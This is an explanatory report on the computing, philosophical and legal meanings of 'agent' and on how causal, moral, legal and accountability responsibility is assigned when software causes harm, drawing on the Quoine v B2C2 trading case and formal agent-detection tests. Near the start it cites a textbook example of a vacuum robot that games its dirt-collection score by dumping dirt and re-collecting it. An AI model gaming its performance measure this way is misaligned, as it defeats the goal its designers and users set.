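# The meaning of "agent" in AI systems and its consequences for responsibility

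## What "agent" means and the kinds of responsibility at stake

In computing, an agent is a system that senses its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal. In law, an agent is a person who acts on someone else's behalf and under that person's control. People now use the word for trading scripts, language models that operate other software, self-driving cars and web-browsing assistants, and they often switch between the two meanings without noticing. Suppose a small law firm's nightly backup script erases the only copy of a client's contract, and the office manager writes to the client, "The agent deleted the file." To a programmer, this means that a program issued a delete command. The client may well take it to mean that somebody at the firm did it, or that an outsider did and the firm is not to blame. The office manager has not mentioned who wrote the script, who set it up or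 who could have stopped it.

### A thing that acts

The earliest English use of "agent" in the Oxford English Dictionary, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency*, is in a 1471 treatise on alchemy, where it meant a force that could act on matter. Artificial intelligence uses the word in a similar sense. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter in a standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, defines an agent as anything that one can view "as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting upon that environment through actuators". Software perceives by receiving keystrokes, file contents and network packets, and acts by writing to the screen, to a file or to the network. The definition includes very simple systems, such as the chapter's running example of a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, whose only rule is to suck if its square is dirty and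 otherwise move to the other one. It also includes the law firm's script, which reads files and deletes some of them.

That definition does not include a goal. Russell and Norvig add one in the next step with a performance measure, which scores the states that the environment passes through. A designer typically chooses this measure, and may choose badly. In their example, a vacuum cleaner scored on how much dirt it collects in a shift does best by dumping the dirt back on the floor and collecting it again. So an agent can pursue a goal in this sense even though the goal, and any mistake in it, came from somebody else.

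They also say that "agent" is a tool for analysing systems, not a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. One could call a pocket calculator an agent that chooses to display "4", but that would not help anyone understand calculators. Another textbook chapter, *Agent Architectures and Hierarchical Control*, counts a worm, a lamp and a corporation as agents. Yet a later edition of Russell and Norvig's book also expects computer agents to operate autonomously, adapt to change, pursue goals and "persist over a prolonged time period". The backup script fits the definition of an agent, but it is doubtful whether it meets these expectations.

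This looseness already bothered people thirty years ago. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, a survey that happens to share the chapter's title, repeated a remark by the computer scientist Carl Hewitt: the question of what an agent is embarrasses agent researchers just as the question of what intelligence is embarrasses AI researchers. They did not think that a field building useful things had to agree on a definition, but they warned that "agent" might become a "noise" term that would confuse the researchers themselves. So they separated a weak notion from a stronger one. On the weak notion an agent has four properties:

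- autonomy: it works without direct intervention by humans or others and has some control over its own actions and internal state
- social ability: it exchanges messages with other agents, and possibly with people
- reactivity: it perceives its environment and responds in good time to changes there
- pro-activeness: it takes the initiative towards a goal and does not only respond

The stronger notion also requires that people describe or build the system using concepts they normally reserve for humans, such as belief, intention and obligation.

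The stronger vocabulary commits its users to very little, judging by an example that Wooldridge and Jennings take from the computer scientist Yoav Shoham. One can coherently describe a light switch as a cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes that we want current. The description is useless because we know how a switch works. Mental vocabulary becomes useful when a system is too complicated for a mechanical explanation to be practical. Whether something counts as an agent therefore depends partly on who is describing it. The programmer who can read the backup script line by line doesn't need to talk about what it "wanted", but the client might. That difference is a sensible basis for choosing an explanation, but not for deciding who pays, since the contract is lost whoever understands the code. The survey did not settle how the word is used. Stan Franklin and Art Graesser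 drew up a taxonomy of rival definitions in 1996, and AI companies have since published their own.

Philosophers usually require more of an agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* notes that in a very broad sense agency is nearly everywhere, since anything that causes a change acts on something. The usual philosophical sense covers only beings that can act intentionally, which a view going back to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson links closely to acting for reasons. If someone turns on a light and unknowingly alerts a burglar, alerting the burglar counts as something they did only because they turned on the light intentionally. Whether software can act in this sense depends on what beliefs and desires are. If it is enough that ascribing them predicts behaviour well, as Daniel Dennett holds, there is no obvious obstacle. If they require inner states that really represent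 the world, it is far from obvious that AI systems have them. An account of "minimal agency" by Barandiaran and colleagues includes bacteria but excludes artificial systems, because it requires a metabolism that maintains itself. An agent in the textbook's sense can therefore delete a file without any agent in the philosophical sense being involved. For this reason, *(No) Separation of Concerns* (Cheong, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a review of 33 philosophy papers on the ethics of AI agents, distinguishes the technical term from the philosophical notion.

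### A person who acts for someone else

In law, "agent" has a definition that people can litigate over. The usual reference in the United States is the Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), the American Law Institute's summary of judge-made law, which courts consult but need not follow. It defines agency as a fiduciary relationship between two persons, a principal and an agent. The principal shows assent to the agent acting on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. Because the relationship is fiduciary, the agent must put the principal's interests ahead of the agent's own.

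Whether one party is legally another's agent depends a good deal on control. Deborah DeMott, in *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, illustrates this with *Batzel v. Smith*, a defamation case about a message on a website. The site's commercial sponsor had given the operator $8,000 and presumably hoped to benefit, but the sponsorship agreement gave it no right to control what the operator published. All the judges therefore agreed that the operator was not the sponsor's agent and that the sponsor was not liable for the operator's conduct.

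Authority determines which of an agent's acts count as the principal's. An agent has actual authority to do whatever the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants done, even without an explicit order. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of an employer who tells an assistant at three in the afternoon to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant pays FedEx $150, though UPS would have charged $100 and the postal service $75. Because the matter was urgent and the employer had named no method, the assistant probably had authority to choose the expensive one.

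Apparent authority protects outsiders who reasonably believe, because of something the principal did, that someone has authority to act for the principal. In a case that DeMott discusses, a man with no formal position at a company called Recovery Express used an email address at its domain to buy scrap railcars from a railway firm, CSX, and his cheque for $115,757.36 bounced. CSX sued Recovery Express and lost. The court accepted that the company had given him the address, but reasoned that if an address were enough, a night watchman could bind a company to the same contracts as its president. Access to a company's systems is not authority to act for the company. This distinction is important for software, which often holds credentials for far more than anyone has asked it to do.

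Under the Restatement, a program can be neither an agent of this kind nor a principal. DeMott explains that both roles require a person, a category that includes corporations and governments but excludes anything unable to hold rights and bear obligations. A program is an instrument of whoever uses it, like a typewriter or a fax machine. This limits the excuses available when a program causes harm. An employer may escape liability for harm an employee causes on a "frolic", an outing of the employee's own outside the scope of the job. For DeMott, a malfunctioning program is never on a frolic, even if neither its designer nor its user foresaw the malfunction. US legislation takes the same view of programs, although its terminology is confusing. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to act without review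 by an individual, and its official commentary calls this a machine and a tool. Here and in later sections, a "tool" is a thing for whose effects the people who make, supply or use it are wholly responsible.

The argument depends on legal standing, so a more capable program does not weaken it, though a legislature could change the rule. Some scholars still want to borrow from agency law. Desai and Riedl cite Jonathan Zittrain's call to take the word "agent" seriously "in its legal and social sense". Kolt (2026) uses agency law and the economics of delegation to identify problems with AI agents (they may have information that their users lack, they exercise discretion, and their loyalty is uncertain), but he doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on systems that are fast and hard to interpret. Desai and Riedl also reject applying agency law directly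 to AI. They treat it as a list of harms to avoid and look to engineering for much of the remedy, for example the fixed set of requests that a shop's server accepts from outside software. But their own comparison of the two fields gives both the same simple definition of an agent, an actor for someone else. That definition does not fit Russell and Norvig's two-square vacuum cleaner, which acts for nobody in particular, and this sort of shorthand is how people start to confuse the two senses.

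### Program, run, state and configuration

With software, it is also unclear what "the agent" refers to. The law firm's backup script is simple enough to examine part by part.

The program is a short file of instructions that does nothing until something starts it. A run is one execution of the program. The office server starts a run at two every morning, and it lasts a few minutes. The configuration is the stored set of choices that each run starts from. For this program, it specifies which folder to copy, which drive to copy it to, when to run, and which user account's permissions to use. For a language model, it would include standing instructions, the choice of model and the tools the model may call. State is stored information from earlier steps that affects later ones. This program's state is a log of all the files that earlier runs have copied. Each run copies any file missing from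 the log, then deletes from the server any logged file that nobody has opened for a year.

In March the office manager buys a new backup drive, enters it in the configuration and throws the old drive away, but nobody changes the log. At two the next morning the log still lists the client's contract, so the script doesn't make a new copy. Nobody has opened the contract for a year, so the script deletes the original.

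The command that deleted the file came from a single run, which ended within minutes. The same program had run on other nights without any problem. The file was lost because a new configuration was combined with an old state, and neither would have done harm alone. Anyone who wants to "switch off the agent" after this has to know whether to stop a run, remove the program, correct the settings or clear the log.

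The textbooks do not settle the matter. Russell and Norvig distinguish the agent function, an abstract table that maps everything perceived so far to an action, from the agent program that implements it on a physical machine. Wooldridge and Jennings suggest picturing an agent as something like a process in the UNIX operating system. A process is a single run, which starts, holds some state and ends. Something that persists for a long time has to be more than a single run. This report uses "persistent agent" for a configuration together with state that passes from one run to the next. By this definition, the law firm has a very modest persistent agent, even though nothing is running for most of the day.

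The case also shows that access can be broader than instructions. The instructions allowed deletion only of old files that had a copy, but the user account had permission to delete anything on the server.

### Four kinds of responsibility

Like "agent", "responsible" has several meanings. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated them with a story about a drunken sea captain, and the essay collection *Hart on Responsibility* lists the four senses he found in it: responsibility that comes with a role, responsibility as cause, liability, and the mental capacity to answer for one's acts. The cases in later sections need a slightly different division, into causal responsibility, moral responsibility, liability and accountability. The lost contract involves all four. The developer is the freelance programmer who wrote the script. The deployer is the firm, which put the script to work and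 gave it access through the office manager. The users are the lawyers who rely on the backups.

Causal responsibility is the easiest kind to assign. The two o'clock run caused the deletion, as did the manager's change of drive and the programmer's decision to let the script rely on its log without checking the drive. A power surge could be responsible for a lost file in the same way, and "the agent deleted the file" is true only in this sense.

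Moral responsibility concerns blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* gives three usual conditions: a causal connection between the person and the outcome, knowledge of the possible consequences and the ability to consider them, and freedom to choose. If the programmer left a note saying "clear the log when you change the drive" and the manager ignored it, much of the blame is the manager's. Without such a note, more of the blame falls on the programmer, who was in a better position to see the danger. The script caused the loss, but it can't be blamed because it can't consider consequences.

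Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or bear a penalty, and people who did nothing wrong can be liable. If a court finds that the manager was negligent in the course of the job, the firm is liable as employer, even if its partners never heard of the log. Conversely, the programmer may deserve most of the blame but owe nothing, because the contract with the firm excluded such claims.

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, an article by Mark Bovens on European government that AI researchers now cite, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify his or her conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum need not be the actor's principal. Courts and professional associations, for instance, hold people to account who never worked for them. In the example, the partners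 might have to explain the loss to the body that regulates lawyers, which could question them about their backups and discipline them, whether or not the client recovers any money. Publishing the script's log on the firm's website would provide transparency, but Bovens doesn't consider that enough for accountability, since no particular forum has to examine the log. He also requires the possibility of consequences, because without it the actor is only volunteering information.

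Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, apply Bovens's definition to AI and conclude that neither the script nor something much more capable could be the actor. They argue that being accountable is a status that institutions confer, like being a company director, which takes more than expertise. Institutions confer it on those they expect to justify their conduct and face consequences, and nobody can sue an AI system, punish it or make it feel remorse. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, are more hopeful. They ask what software would need to give accounts to other programs or to people, and divide the process into information, debate and sanction. A program can report what it did, and a language model can answer questions about the report. They expect that a rational program would also put more effort into goals for which it might face a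 sanction. But the remedies they survey include compensating the person harmed, as well as correcting errors and preventing repetition, and only somebody who owns money could compensate the law firm's client.

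## Scripts: a trading program in a Singapore court

The law firm's backup script is an agent under Russell and Norvig's definition, but so is every other program if receiving input counts as sensing and producing output as acting. In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (1996), Franklin and Graesser wanted a definition that would separate agents from ordinary programs. They reviewed ten existing definitions and found two common uses of the word behind them: one who acts, and one who acts in place of another with permission. They reasoned that anyone who acts in another's place also acts, so they set out to define only acting.

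By their definition, an autonomous agent belongs to some environment, which it both senses and acts on. It does so "over time, in pursuit of its own agenda", and its actions make a difference to what it senses afterwards. Taken clause by clause, this requires:

- an environment: a system is an agent only in relation to some surroundings, so a robot with nothing but visual sensors stops being one in the dark
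- sensing and acting: nobody else has to feed the system its input or interpret its output
- time: the system keeps acting for a while and does not just produce one answer
- its own agenda: this sounds more demanding than it is, because a designer may have put the goals there
- an effect on later sensing: what the system does now changes what it will detect later

A thermostat meets Franklin and Graesser's definition of an agent. It measures the temperature of a room and switches on the heating, which changes the next reading, and it does this all day to reach a temperature that somebody else chose. Franklin and Graesser accepted this result as one of the risks of having a definition. A payroll program doesn't meet the definition, because its payments would not normally affect what it senses later, and because it runs once and then "goes into a coma, waiting to be called again".

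Franklin and Graesser asked in passing what would follow if the payroll program called itself on a certain day of the month, but they did not answer. A timer alone would not be enough, since paying the staff in June does not change the hours they work in July. The backup script comes closer, because the files it deletes tonight will be missing when it runs tomorrow. Whether it acts "over time" depends on what one takes the agent to be. No run lasts more than a few minutes, and Franklin and Graesser explain this clause as "a continuously running process", so on a strict reading the script fails. But if the agent is the configuration together with the log, it has been at work for as long as the firm has used it. This looser reading seems more sensible. A thermostat that switched on once a minute to take a reading would heat the room just as well, and nobody would think it had become a different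 sort of thing.

### "Electronic agents" in American law

US law applies the word "agent" to scheduled scripts. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999) is a model law for the states, and the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a guide by the law firm Proskauer. The act defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that starts an action or responds to electronic records, in whole or in part, without an individual's review. This definition doesn't require feedback, duration or goals, so a payroll program that sends out payments on the last day of the month without anyone checking them would qualify.

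Congress passed a federal counterpart, the E-SIGN Act, in 2000. Its definition of "electronic agent" in the U.S. Code is almost the same, but specifies that the program acts without review "at the time of the action or response". A program is therefore still an electronic agent if somebody writes its rules beforehand and inspects the results afterwards.

Both acts address the worry that a contract might be invalid because no human looked at it. The official commentary on the uniform act gives the example of a computer that someone has programmed to order goods when inventory reaches certain levels. The purchase order is that person's act, just as if the person or an employee had typed it. Under the Maine Legislature's *Automated transaction*, one state's version of the rule, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions".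 According to the commentary, the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. E-SIGN, the U.S. Code chapter on *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*, forbids denying a contract legal effect solely because electronic agents helped to make it, as long as their action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

That person is never the program, because the uniform act's list of persons includes individuals, corporations, trusts, partnerships and government bodies, but not software. An electronic agent therefore cannot be a party to the contract it forms, or owe anything under it. The act treats it as a tool, even though the name suggests a representative. This is in line with the Restatement's position that a program is an instrument of its user. The commentary's general rule is that whoever employs a tool is responsible for the results, "since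 the tool has no independent volition of its own".

Errors are harder to deal with. Under the uniform act, an individual who makes a slip while dealing with somebody else's electronic agent, such as typing 1,000 instead of 100, can back out if the program offered no chance to correct it. The individual must report the slip promptly, return the goods, and not have benefited from them. When the error is the machine's, the act generally leaves it to the ordinary law of mistake. That law depends heavily on what each side knew, and in a fully automated transaction there may be nobody on either side who knew anything about the deal.

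### Ten bitcoins for one ether

*Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd*, decided by the Singapore Court of Appeal in 2020, arose from a password change at a cryptocurrency exchange. Quoine ran the exchange, where users could trade bitcoin for ether, another digital currency. It was also the main market-maker, constantly placing its own buy and sell orders so that users had somebody to trade with. Quoine's chief technical officer estimated that the company made about 98% of the market-making trades. A program called the Quoter set the prices of these orders from prices on other exchanges. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed the passwords for several critical systems but neglected to make the matching changes to the Quoter, which lost its outside data and stopped placing orders to trade ether for bitcoin. No alert appeared because the alert setting was off. Over the next six days other traders used up most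 of the remaining orders.

B2C2, an English trading firm, made markets on the same exchange. One of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had designed its software almost single-handedly. The software took the 20 best orders on the exchange, ignored any that were too small, and worked out a price. It then passed that price through a chain of further strategies before placing an order. The software would easily pass Franklin and Graesser's test, because it ran continuously with little human help and its orders and trades changed the market it read next.

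The chain could not run without a starting price, so Boonen wrote in a fallback, which he called a "deep price", for times when the exchange had too few orders to base one on. He first set the fallback for selling ether at a very high number of bitcoins, then cut it to 50 and finally to 10. The market rate in April 2017 was about 0.04 bitcoins.

By the night of 19 April, so few orders were left that Quoine's software, which estimated the cost of buying back borrowed ether from the orders on offer, classed two customers, Pulsar Trading Capital and Yu Tomita, as unlikely to repay what they had borrowed from the exchange. To close their positions, it automatically bought ether for them at the best available price, which was now B2C2's fallback. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoins for about 309 ether, roughly 250 times the market rate. Pulsar owned only about 13.5 bitcoins in total, but the exchange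 did not check whether customers could cover such purchases.

At 6.15 the next morning B2C2 emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown" and asked for an urgent call. Quoine cancelled the trades that day and reversed the payments. B2C2 sued for breach of contract, relying on the exchange's terms, under which a filled order was irreversible.

### Whose knowledge counts

Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one party is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knows it. A court can also set a contract aside if the other party ought to have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably. An earlier Singapore case shows how this works when people place the orders themselves. An employee of an online shop accidentally priced a $3,854 laser printer at $66, and a group of buyers ordered hundreds of them. The court found that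 the buyers knew the price was an error, so they could not enforce the sales.

In the Quoine case, nobody at B2C2 knew that the trades were happening or that somebody had made a mistake. If only knowledge at the moment of contracting counted, a firm that traded through software could never know of a mistake, and it could keep every windfall. Quoine proposed that the court imagine the parties meeting on the floor of an exchange and ask what they would have known and agreed there. The trial judge thought this wholly artificial, because the parties had chosen to trade without any such meeting. Quoine also argued at trial that the law should treat trading algorithms as the legal agents of the firms that use them. The judge declined to rule on the legal relationship between computers and the people who control them, and compared the software to a kitchen blender. He did accept Quoine's suggestion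 that a court should look at what the programmer knew, but Quoine lost under that test.

Four of the five appeal judges agreed with him. They started from the fact that B2C2's software was deterministic. It always produced the same output from the same input and could not develop responses of its own, so everything it did at midnight resulted from something a person had decided earlier. A court can therefore trace the price back to the programmer and ask why he wrote the program that way. Under the test the Singapore Court of Appeal adopted, the court considers whether he knew, or ought to have known, that only a party acting under a mistake would ever accept the offer, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that. He need not have foreseen the particular mistake. The inquiry also covers what he learns after he finishes the code. If Boonen had found out on 15 April that the Quoter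 was down and had left his program running in the hope of a windfall, that knowledge would have counted against B2C2. The court was in effect examining the lasting configuration, parts of which dated from 2016, as well as the few minutes in which the trades took place.

The judges' findings favoured Boonen. They accepted that he had included the fallback mainly to keep the program running and to protect the firm if something unexpected happened. He knew that orders at that price might reach the exchange, but he thought it unlikely that anyone would accept them and had not considered in detail how that might happen. There was no evidence that he had thought about customers with borrowed ether. To have known of their mistake in advance, he would have had to foresee what the judges called "a perfect storm of events". His email showed only what he thought after the contracts existed.

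The trades therefore stood, and Quoine was liable for cancelling them, but the amount was left for another hearing. The majority also rejected the defence at common law on a separate ground. It considered the two customers' mistake to be about whether the exchange would work properly, not about a term of their contracts with B2C2. The judges then considered Boonen's knowledge on the assumption that there had been a relevant mistake, so the rule about programmers is less firmly established than the result might suggest.

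Lord Mance, who dissented, thought the majority was asking about the wrong moment. In an ordinary case, a court looks at what the parties could see of the market when they made the deal. The majority's rule looks instead at what the programmer knew, though he could not have known the circumstances. To succeed, Quoine would have had to show either that Boonen had foreseen the events of that night or that he believed any trade at his fallback price had to be a mistake. Lord Mance would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought, knowing what had happened. B2C2 was connected to 15 exchanges and could see that the market had not moved, and its own email showed what a reasonable trader would have thought. He wrote that "computers are outworkers, not overlords" and that using one should not bind people to a deal that anybody would recognise at once as the result of a breakdown.

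He would have let the customers' side undo the trades under the more flexible rules of equity, which allow a court to protect outsiders. That protection matters when software can resell what it has bought before a person can step in. B2C2's program had already sold almost a third of the bitcoins on other exchanges, but B2C2 did not argue that this prevented the trades from being undone. He gave little weight to Quoine's carelessness, because the same thing could have happened if a mouse had eaten through a cable.

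The majority answered that the parties had agreed to be bound by whatever their programs did within the limits of their programming, and had not bargained for a final chance to reject a trade. Quoine could have reserved a right to cancel abnormal trades in its terms, as other exchanges did, and it added such a clause in September 2017. Traders also need to know that a completed trade is final, and a trader might claim a "fundamental error" after any loss. Applying Lord Mance's test to a price five times the market rate would take a good deal of judgement.

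But the majority's rule can awkwardly favour a less careful programmer. B2C2 was safe partly because Boonen had not thought much about how a trade at ten bitcoins could occur. If he had listed every way it could happen and found only errors, B2C2 would have been in a worse position. The law treats deliberately shutting one's eyes to the obvious as actual knowledge, but that does not cover someone who never considered the matter. On these facts, Lord Mance's result seems fairer, because B2C2 recognised the error within hours and had given up very little.

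### When no programmer chose the price

The majority's rule works only if a person chose the output, or chose a rule that leads to it, for reasons that a court can examine. Boonen had typed in the number 10, and he could explain in the witness box why it was no longer 50. The majority put a lot of weight on the software being deterministic, but that is not quite the same requirement. If a program picks its fallback price at random between 9 and 11 bitcoins, it is not deterministic, yet somebody chose the range and a court can ask why. An engineer can also run a trained neural network so that the same input always gives the same output, although nobody ever decided what price it should quote when the exchange is nearly empty.

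Suppose B2C2 had replaced his fallback with a model trained on past trades, and the model had quoted 10 that same night. The contracts would presumably still bind B2C2, because the firm put the program to work and agreed to trade through it. An act can be attributed to a firm even if no one there foresaw it. In the United States, the official commentary on the uniform act anticipated programs that learn from experience and modify their own instructions, and left the courts to interpret "electronic agent" accordingly.

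Attributing knowledge is harder. The engineers would know how they had trained the model, and perhaps that it behaved oddly when data were scarce, but none of them would have chosen the price of 10 or had a reason for it. On a strict reading of the majority's test, nobody would have known that only a mistaken buyer would accept the offer, and nobody would have set out to exploit one. B2C2 would then have a stronger claim to its windfall than it had with a program that its director understood line by line, which is hard to defend. The trial judge expected the law to develop further for a computer that might have "a mind of its own". *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, an article on unilateral mistake in Singapore, discusses whose mental state should count when such a system makes a contract with no human involved at the time.

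The majority's judgment partly answers this, because it also counts what the person running the algorithm learns before the contract exists. A firm that saw its model quote absurd prices in testing, and switched it on anyway to profit from other people's errors, would have trouble defending its trades, while a firm that had never tested the model might not. This approach moves attention from the developer to the deployer, a distinction that hardly mattered in Quoine because Boonen was both the programmer and a director of B2C2. If B2C2 had bought its software from a supplier, the supplier's programmer might have known things that nobody at B2C2 did, and it is not obvious why that knowledge should count against B2C2.

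Lord Mance's test avoids this difficulty because a court can ask what a reasonable trader would have thought of a price, whether a person, a fixed rule or a trained model produced it. But the court needs something to compare the price with. Ten bitcoins for one ether was plainly wrong because other exchanges were showing 0.04. If two programs negotiate a one-off contract with no going rate, a strange term may be a mistake or just a good bargain, and a reasonable trader might not be able to tell which.

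## Formal tests for whether a system is an agent

When no programmer chose a program's output, it is useful to know whether the program itself was pursuing a goal. Franklin and Graesser's definition is too loose to determine this, since even a thermostat meets it. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed stricter tests, and two of them are precise enough to try on a simulated system.

### Goals as a shorter explanation

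The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways in which people predict what things will do. The physical stance uses physics, as when predicting how a stone will fall. The design stance skips the physics and relies on what a thing was built to do, as when predicting that an alarm clock will ring. The intentional stance is more useful for a chess opponent, and involves assuming that the opponent wants to win, knows where the pieces are and will choose a sensible move. For Dennett, a thing is an agent if the intentional stance predicts its behavior well, so a chess program can qualify as easily as a person.

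*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses three examples to show when the intentional stance is worth taking. Newton's laws directly give the parabola along which a stone falls, whereas saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves the parabola unexplained. For a thermostat, the mechanical description "if it is too cold, start heating" and the intentional description "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple. The third example is the policy network of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program. The network only reacts to the current position, but a mechanical description of it would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" takes one line.

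They turned this comparison into a calculation. An observer records what a system perceives and what it does, and considers two kinds of explanation. On the first, the system is a device, which follows a fixed mapping from situations to actions. On the second, it is an agent, which has a goal and mostly takes the best action towards it. For each kind, the observer averages over all the explanations of that kind, giving more weight to those that seemed more plausible beforehand, and works out how probable the recorded actions would be. Call the result *D* for devices and *G* for agents. If the observer starts out undecided between the two kinds, Bayes' rule gives

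probability that the system is an agent = *G* / (*G* + *D*)

In an invented example, a cart in a warehouse can move in four directions. An observer assumes that, if the cart has a goal, it is equally likely to be heading for any of four loading bays and makes the best move nine times in ten. The cart makes six moves, each in a different situation. Each move is the best one for reaching the north bay and a wrong one for the other bays. A cart heading for the north bay would do this with probability 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. The observer gave that bay a one in four chance, and the other three bays add almost nothing, so *G* is about 0.13. A device has one fixed move for each situation, but the observer has no idea which, so *D* is (1/4)⁶, or about 0.00024. The probability that the cart is an agent is therefore about 99.8%.

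Now suppose that the cart reaches the north bay down a straight aisle, so that it meets the same situation six times and moves north each time. *G* is the same as before, but a single rule now covers all six moves, so the goal replaces one rule instead of six. *D* therefore rises to 1/4, and the probability that the cart is an agent falls to about 35%.

Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's move could depend only on its last move and on what was directly in front of it. An agent's goal was to reach one of the balloons. The numbers below are the negative natural logarithms of *D* and *G*, so a lower number means a better explanation. For the triangle that goes straight to the magenta balloon, the two numbers differ by 6.85, so its moves were over 900 times as probable for an agent as for a device.

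| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | agent |
| Changes balloon midway, and the observer allows for changes of goal | 64.49 | 30.30 | agent |
| Same path, but the observer assumes a single goal | 64.49 | 92.14 | device |
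| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | device, by a small margin |

The method tolerates some incompetence, since the triangle that took nearly twice as long as necessary was still classified as an agent. The path with the change of balloon is more awkward, because the triangle made exactly the same moves in both rows and the verdict changed with the observer's assumption about whether agents change goals. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call the result a subjective probability, which reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge.

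### Would it have acted differently?

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object in *Discovering Agents* that the Bayesian method considers only what a system actually does, and so may mistake a lucky fit for the pursuit of a goal. Their example is a rock that stops the water in a pipe very well because it happens to be the right size. They also point out that the method is less useful when a system has only a few possible behaviours, because the mapping is then already as short to describe as any goal. B2C2's fallback price looks like a lucky fit. Someone who saw only the trades of 19 April might well think the software was trying to exploit desperate buyers, but it would have started from ten bitcoins on any night when the exchange had too few orders.

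Kenton and colleagues propose instead that an agent is a system that would change how it chooses actions if those actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. The rock would stay the same size if somebody widened the pipe.

The paper's simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the ground is icy, so it goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is in the right square with probability 0.9 and in the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, compared with 0.3 if it chooses left, so it should choose right.

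An ordinary causal diagram of the mouse example has three variables: the mouse's choice, its position, and whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues add a "mechanism variable" for each one, which represents how that variable depends on the others. The mechanism for position is how slippery the ice is, the mechanism for getting the cheese is where the cheese tends to be, and the mechanism for the choice is the mouse's decision rule.

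An experimenter can intervene in two ways. The first is to push the mouse to the left once, which changes its position but teaches it nothing useful for later. The second is to change a mechanism, such as the ice, permanently and keep putting the mouse back on the grid until its behaviour settles, so that it can learn about the change. If the ice now sends the mouse the wrong way three times out of four, a mouse that wants cheese on the right should start choosing left. The mouse should also switch to left if the experimenter moves the cheese instead, and it should go back to choosing right if both change at once.

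The discovery procedure uses many such interventions:

1. Hold everything fixed except two variables, change one of them, and see whether the other responds. If it does, draw an arrow from the first to the second. Repeat this for every pair, including the mechanisms. For the mouse, this produces arrows to its decision rule from the ice and from the location of the cheese.
2. Find out what the mouse values for its own sake by cutting off later consequences. If its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, it stops responding to changes in the ice, so it cared about its position only as a means. It still responds to the location of the cheese, because nothing in the diagram comes after the cheese.
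3. Cut off the effects of the choice itself. If the mouse ends up in the same place whatever it chooses, it has no reason to change its rule when the cheese moves. Its earlier response must have been for the sake of the consequences.
4. Where an arrow passes both of these checks, label the variable at its start as a goal and the one at its end as a decision. Decisions and goals that such arrows connect belong to one agent.

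The procedure doesn't require anyone to specify in advance who the decision-maker is or what it wants. Kenton and colleagues prove that it finds the right diagram, but only under strong assumptions. For instance, agents must always choose the best option, and the experimenter must be able to make any change to a mechanism and let the agents learn about it. A real mouse or company would not meet these conditions exactly.

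The procedure goes wrong in a case that bears on responsibility. Kenton and colleagues consider a robot that helps a person and has exactly the same goal, but can learn the person's preferences only by watching what they do. The procedure assigns both the robot's and the person's decisions to a single agent. Kenton and colleagues treat this as a defect to fix in later work, and it is a serious one for anyone interested in blame. The more closely an assistant shares an employer's aims, the harder it is to tell the two apart with this test, but under agency law a loyal assistant is still a separate person who can be sued.

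### The script and its author

Kenton and colleagues count a thermostat as an agent only when it is considered together with the process that created it. Suppose somebody alters the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat by itself does not adapt, because it will still switch the heater on whenever the room is cold. But if its designers had known about the change, they would probably have built a different thermostat, so the larger system does adapt.

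The law firm's backup script works the same way, and the office manager effectively tested it by changing the drive. Deleting a logged file used to free space, but with the new drive it destroyed the only copy. The script's rule stayed the same, so it fails the test.

The script and the programmer together pass the test, because the programmer would presumably have made the script check the drive before deleting anything if they had known that the firm would change the drive and leave the log alone. The script and the office manager also pass, because the manager would have cleared the log if anyone had explained what it did. The same command deleted the same file in each version, and the test gives no reason to prefer one boundary over another. The majority in the Quoine case did choose a boundary when it looked beyond B2C2's software to the man who wrote it, but it did so on legal grounds.

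The test also assumes that anyone who might adapt to a change finds out about it. In March, nobody told the programmer about the new drive. The programmer would have acted differently if informed, which rules out indifference to the client's files. But the dispute will probably be about who should have informed whom, which the test doesn't address.

When a system learns, the boundary drawn around it for the test has to include the learning process. Kenton and colleagues discuss reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. They count the training process as an agent, but generally not the finished program, because it no longer responds to changes in what its actions do once training stops. By the same reasoning, a system that keeps learning from stored state could pass the test over several weeks even if each run would fail on its own.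 A language model is harder to classify because, although its training is over, it may choose a different command if someone tells it that the original one has become irreversible.

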